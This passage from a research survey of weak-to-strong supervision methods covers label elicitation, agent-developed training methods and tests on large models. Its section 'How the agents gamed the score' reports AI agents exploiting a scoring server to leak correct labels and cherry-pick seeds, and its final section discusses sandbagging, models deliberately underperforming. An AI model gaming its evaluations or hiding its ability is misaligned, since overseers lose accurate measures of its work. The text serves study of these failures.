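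Shao and colleagues avoided this failure by collecting the majority answers once, before training, so the model could not increase its reward by changing them. They also trained for only 300 steps. Some of their majority labels were still wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B and found that very common answers were generally right and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately common answers could be either, so a majority vote is least reliable on the problems where correct labels would help most.

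### Why some students learn and others memorise

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama stopped improving early even though its responses were more varied than Qwen's. Training therefore had different responses to choose between, but in mathematics Llama's reasoning more often failed to support its answers, even when the answers were correct. The researchers call a response faithful when its reasoning justifies the answer. In all three subjects, the model that learned best had the widest variety of faithful responses.

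A language model judged which responses were faithful, with only a small check by people. The comparison covers only two model families, which differ in many other ways. The length of the learning phase doesn't perfectly predict the gain, since the general Qwen model levelled off well before the mathematical one but gained slightly more on MATH-500.

To test whether better preparation would help, the researchers started with the base version of Llama3.2-3B. They trained one copy on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned both on solutions to 43,500 problems, either with long reasoning traces or with the final solutions only. Finally, they trained each version with reinforcement learning, using eight examples, data with 70% of the answers wrong, or majority-vote rewards.

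The version with both the extra text and the reasoning traces improved most in all three settings. Reasoning traces without the extra text gave modest gains with eight examples and with majority-vote rewards, but no meaningful gain with wrong answers. Versions trained on final solutions mostly failed to improve. The reasoning traces also made the models' responses more faithful, but they changed the responses' length and content too, so these results don't prove that faithfulness caused the gains.

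The final answers in the traces had been verified, so the repaired Llama model had already received much correct supervision before the weak supervision began. It would be useful to know whether a weak model's traces could prepare a model like Llama as well as these did.

### Can a model label its own training data?

If a strong model can produce good labels by itself, a weak supervisor may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method that looks for labels that fit together. For a set of examples D, it tries to maximise

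$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

where y_i is the label of example x_i, D_{-i} is all the other labelled examples, I counts the contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is called mutual predictability. It is high when the model can confidently predict each label after reading the others.

For instance, the data might include the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. If the model has some concept of harmlessness, the labels will be easiest for it to predict when the first two claims are labelled true and their reverses false.

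Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, and the model labels it after reading all the current labels.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

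The model then trains on the finished labels. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, whether answers about common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two chatbot replies was better (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The students were Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the rest. Accuracy is in per cent:

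| Task | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Blog authors | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each came from one human annotator. People were right about the blog authors only about 60% of the time, so the model's own labels were more useful than human labels would have been.

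Wen and colleagues also tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked. They added random errors to correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's own. Putting these labels in the prompt gave substantially worse results than using the model's own. One possible reason is that the model would have made its own errors anyway, so seeing them did little further harm.

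The researchers also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used those labels to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, an assistant trained with this reward model matched one trained with human labels, although it did worse in mathematics and code. The method failed when the labels were meant to reflect an arbitrary preference, chosen by the researchers, for poems that mention the sun. The model had no way to discover that preference, so its labels were no better than guesses.

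### How much does the search for labels add?

Much simpler methods achieve similar results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correctly labelled ones. Similarly, Yang and colleagues had found that four unchecked solutions from a weak model produced most of the student's improvement on GSM8K.

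Feeding the model's own predictions back into the prompt, while keeping them consistent, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. But when the training set grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while all the simple methods improved less, did not improve or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large amounts of correct data teach the model something new, and that its own labels can't do this.

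They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, even with the same settings. Without correct labels, a developer would not know when to stop. They also point out that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used information from the correct labels, so that result was not fully unsupervised.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer labels that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. It argues that pretraining provides the best available starting assumption about how the data arose, and that favouring labels that fit this assumption reduces overfitting. But labels can be jointly likely because they track something other than the truth.

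Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several simple methods on this problem, using either no labels or only labels for much easier questions. When they added text to GSM8K problems saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

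The methods also produced similar confidence levels for mathematical solutions and political opinions, although only the solutions have a definite right answer. Finding malicious computer commands was difficult when nearly all the training examples were safe. The best result came from a classifier trained only on easy, correctly labelled comparisons of numbers. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so only 67% of the time.

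Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that a weak supervisor could be most valuable when a strong model doesn't know which criterion to apply, although the study did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. A strong model can often judge school mathematics without help, but it may need someone to indicate that the task is about accuracy rather than politics, or that the best poems are those that mention the sun. A weak supervisor could convey the criterion even if many of its labels were wrong.

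### Verified information and controls in the main studies

The table lists what each weak model supplied, what verified information also entered the experiment, and whether the researchers ran a comparison without the weak model:

| Study | Weak model supplied | Verified information | Comparison without the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Worked solutions | Correct solutions for training most teachers | Partial: no examples from another source |
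| Yuan and colleagues | Reasoning traces | Rewards in teacher's training; answer key for sorting traces | Partial: direct reinforcement learning, but not the student's own traces |
| Bansal and colleagues | Low-cost solutions | Answer key for filtering | Yes: the student's own solutions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token scores | Traces from a much stronger model | Yes: more attempts by the large model |
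| Feng and colleagues | Policy shift | Rewards in teacher's training | Yes: direct reinforcement learning |
| Park and colleagues | Policy shift | Rewards for teacher and student | Yes: rewards only |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Eight-token continuations | Rewards for student | Yes: the student's own continuations |
| Sun and colleagues | Scores for each step | Human step labels and answers, mostly for easy problems | Yes: majority vote |
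| Jin and colleagues | Criticism | Answer checks for filtering critiques | No: revision without criticism missing |
| Ye, Wang and colleagues | Agents' attempts | Demonstrations and environment scores | Partial: own attempts, but without the tree |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | Game-playing attempts | Environment rewards | Yes: rewards only |
| Nie and colleagues | Workflows | Graded validation problems | Partial: strong designer, but untrained |
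| Asawa and colleagues | Advice | Graded answers | Yes, on one task: direct training |

Every study in the table used some verified information or help from a stronger model. Where researchers ran the full comparison, the weak model's contribution ranged from small (the eight-token continuations) to decisive (the game-playing scouts).

### What a convincing experiment needs

To show that a weak supervisor caused the improvement, an experiment needs several comparisons:

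- **The student's best score before training.** Researchers should try several prompts, including some with a few worked examples, since a poor prompt can create an apparent gain of 20 points or more.
- **The same verified information without the weak model.** If the method uses an answer key, rewards or test results, the comparison should use them too, with the same total computation. That total should include the computation spent on training the weak model.
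- **The strong model's own output in place of the weak model's.** Both sets of solutions, criticisms or attempts should go through the same selection process. This would show whether the weak model contributed anything that the strong model could not have produced for itself.
- **An uninformative supervisor.** Random rewards, or criticism written for a different problem, would show how much comes from extra training or a second attempt. For labels, a further comparison should match the weak supervisor's accuracy but scatter the errors at random.
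- **New problems, several model families and repeated runs.** The problems should be newer than the models. Researchers should report average results as well as the best run, because the results of random rewards vary so much.

Some of the new problems should also differ in kind from the training problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with correct rewards to work out which inputs to a short program would produce a given output. The model reached about 90% accuracy on new programs of the same kind, but only 6% on programs whose outputs differed in length from their inputs. On these programs, it often stopped reasoning step by step and tried possible inputs one after another until it ran out of space.

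## Do the methods carry over to other tasks and larger models?

Some methods developed on one task have also worked on others, though less reliably on code than on mathematics. Evidence from very large models is scarce. One method did not measurably improve a commercial model. However, a smaller model's reasoning improved open models with up to a trillion parameters on one kind of puzzle.

### Methods developed by AI agents

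Researchers usually test a weak-to-strong method on the kind of task they developed it for. But in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 develop methods on one task, judging which of two chatbot replies is better, and then applied two of the methods to other tasks. The teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model.

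The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work. The project cost about $18,000.

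This comparison favours the agents, which had far more working time. They could also submit as often as they liked, so the test scores influenced the methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was in effect a validation set.

### How the winning methods work

The best of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It relies mostly on the student:

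1. The strong model reads each pair of replies in both orders. A search through its internal activations looks for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones and reverses when the order does. The search needs no labels, but it can't tell which end of the direction means "better", so a majority of the weak labels decides.
2. The student trains on the weak labels, with more weight on examples where the label agrees with this direction.
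3. The method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward those that make its judgements more confident and more consistent. This step uses no labels either.
4. Sixteen students trained this way combine their predictions.

The score in the third step is the average over many examples of

$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big) \times |2p - 1|$$

where p is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and p′ is its probability for whichever reply comes first after the order is swapped. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 prefers the same reply both times and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 both times simply prefers whatever comes first, and scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

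Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels. The untrained strong model first gives its own opinion of each pair, using several prompts and both orders. The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example and combines the two opinions by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The probability that A is better is

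$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the corrected label still favours A. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the label would favour B. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's reliability.

A third method (PGR 0.75) keeps the half of the data where the weak labels best fit the similarities the strong model finds between examples. The neighbour theorem uses a similar idea, that a student can correct a teacher's mistake when neighbouring examples are labelled correctly. A simpler method (PGR 0.68) trains the student first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them.

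### From chat to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

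In both cases, the student judged whether an existing solution was correct. A method that improves this kind of checking may not help a model write proofs or programs.

Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics. Any method that uses the student to correct its teacher carries the same risk.

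The methods can also fail when the task stays the same but the data changes. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain training on weak labels often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data shifted. Their method uses several weak models and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It beat other methods by over 30% on shifted data, in tests on images, text classification and preferences.

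### How the agents gamed the score

In mathematics and code, the agents also found ways to avoid the weak-to-strong problem. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and marked that answer as correct. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right.

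Other tricks exploited the scoring server. For the five examples they were least sure about, agents changed one prediction at a time, resubmitted and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. They also tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next one.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some of the tricks also passed the tests on harder, unfamiliar problems because the same patterns appeared there, so the researchers recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

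### Is code really harder than mathematics?

Other weak-to-strong experiments also show smaller gains on code. With the proxy-teacher method of Yu and colleagues, the student improved far more on mathematics than on code. Much of the difference arose because the small teacher had itself gained less on code from reinforcement learning, 6.7 points compared with 33.9 on mathematics. The student matched all of the teacher's gain on mathematics and about half of its gain on code.

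The choice of models can also affect comparisons between tasks. In the main experiments by Park and colleagues, reverse distillation had a much larger advantage over reinforcement learning alone on mathematics than on code, but only the code student was a base model. When both students were base models, the advantage was 3.5 points on mathematics and 4.4 on code. The code student also beat its teacher on three of the four benchmarks and nearly matched it on the fourth.

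These results suggest that code is not inherently unsuitable for weak supervision. One practical disadvantage is that two correct programs can look completely different, so methods that compare final answers, such as majority voting, can't be used without running the programs.

Training in one subject can also help in another. Yu and colleagues tested the student model they had trained on mathematics on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and its score rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the teacher's 51.8%. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, its score rose only from 26.3% to 27.0%, while ordinary imitation of the teacher lowered the score slightly.

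### A trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic describes its Sonnet 4 trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the trial used the method that corrects labels with Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. Anthropic tried only that method, so the trial doesn't show whether the best one would have worked on Sonnet 4.

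Wen and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one for code. They asked the base model to choose between replies with a single token, A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the earlier example, if the strong model had given reply A a 52% chance instead of 80%, the result would have been 0.42, and the label would have followed the teacher. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's true preferences and that letting it reason before choosing might help, but they did not test this.

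A later Anthropic study had more encouraging results for larger models, although it was not a weak-to-strong experiment. Agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents used. Anthropic plans further work on production-grade models.

### Steering models with up to a trillion parameters

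*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest models in this literature. Two copies of a small model first take turns writing a chain of thought. One copy stays frozen and gives the final answer. Reinforcement learning trains the other copy, the teacher, by rewarding it when that answer is correct. A larger model then replaces the frozen copy, and neither model is trained further. The two models exchange ordinary text, so they can come from different families.

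One problem was to find the area of an octagon inside a square with a perimeter of 108 cm. A 4-billion-parameter student working alone answered 526.5. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the shared reasoning returned to the idea of subtracting the square's corners, and the student correctly calculated 729 − 162 = 567.

Overall, however, this small teacher made little difference. On mathematics, the student scored 96.9% alone and 96.1% with the teacher. On logical reasoning, it scored 81.2% alone and 82.8% with the teacher, a gain of two questions out of 128. A teacher trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a partner, lowered both scores.

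The larger teacher was Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters. The test was ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. Models made three attempts at each of 96 puzzles. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, scored at best 78.1% alone and 81.6% with the teacher, a gain of ten correct attempts out of 288. Kimi-K2.6, with a trillion parameters, gained 11.5 points. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion, gained 17.7 points in its medium reasoning mode and 5.2 in its full mode.

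Some of the gains for Kimi and Nemotron may come from how the answers were collected. When the shared reasoning reached its length limit, the researchers ended it and asked the student for an answer. A student working alone had to stop reasoning and answer without being prompted, so it could lose points by reaching the limit first. In a fairer baseline, the researchers would also have asked this student for an answer at the limit.

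### What can a gap between small models stand for?

Most other experiments use far smaller models. These are typical pairings, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| Study | Weak model | Strong model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, mathematics | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Ye, Wang and colleagues | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.5 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
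| Yang and colleagues | 2 | 70 | 35 |
| Liang and colleagues | 276 | 975 | 3.5 |

Kimi-K2.6 has 250 times as many parameters as the student that Anthropic's agents worked with, although it uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their strongest models.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of the gap in ability between teacher and student. Qwen3-4B is from a newer generation than its Qwen1.5 teacher, so the gap is wider than their eightfold difference in size suggests. *EnsemW2S* (2025) concludes that capability is a better measure than size. In its tests on school science questions, making a very small GPT-2 teacher more accurate did not improve students that were much larger.

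There is also no reliable rule for what happens as the gap between teacher and student widens. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess. On alignment tasks, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. But going from 3 to 7 billion parameters brought larger gains than going from 1.5 to 3 billion, so the student's ability matters as well as the gap.

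Experiments with small models can show that a student is able to overrule flawed supervision, and they take little compute, which makes them useful for comparing methods and discarding those that fail. They are less useful for predicting which methods will work best with frontier models. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models, but they expect some might work with more capable ones. Agents that select methods using small models could therefore discard methods needed for large models.

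A gap between two models also differs from a gap between people and a model. Experimenters can measure PGR only on tasks with known answers, and people can already do or check many of those tasks. They can't measure it on the hardest cases for human supervision, where nobody has the answers.

### Would the strong model show what it can do?

These experiments also assume that the strong model does not sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than it can. If it did, its answers would be a misleading guide to its ability. Methods that use the student's answers to correct its teacher would be especially vulnerable, because they treat confident and consistent answers as evidence of the truth. The 2026 study *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested models trained to underperform. Weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning recovered most of the models' ability,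 while reinforcement learning alone mostly did not. Success depended on the models being unable to distinguish training from deployment.
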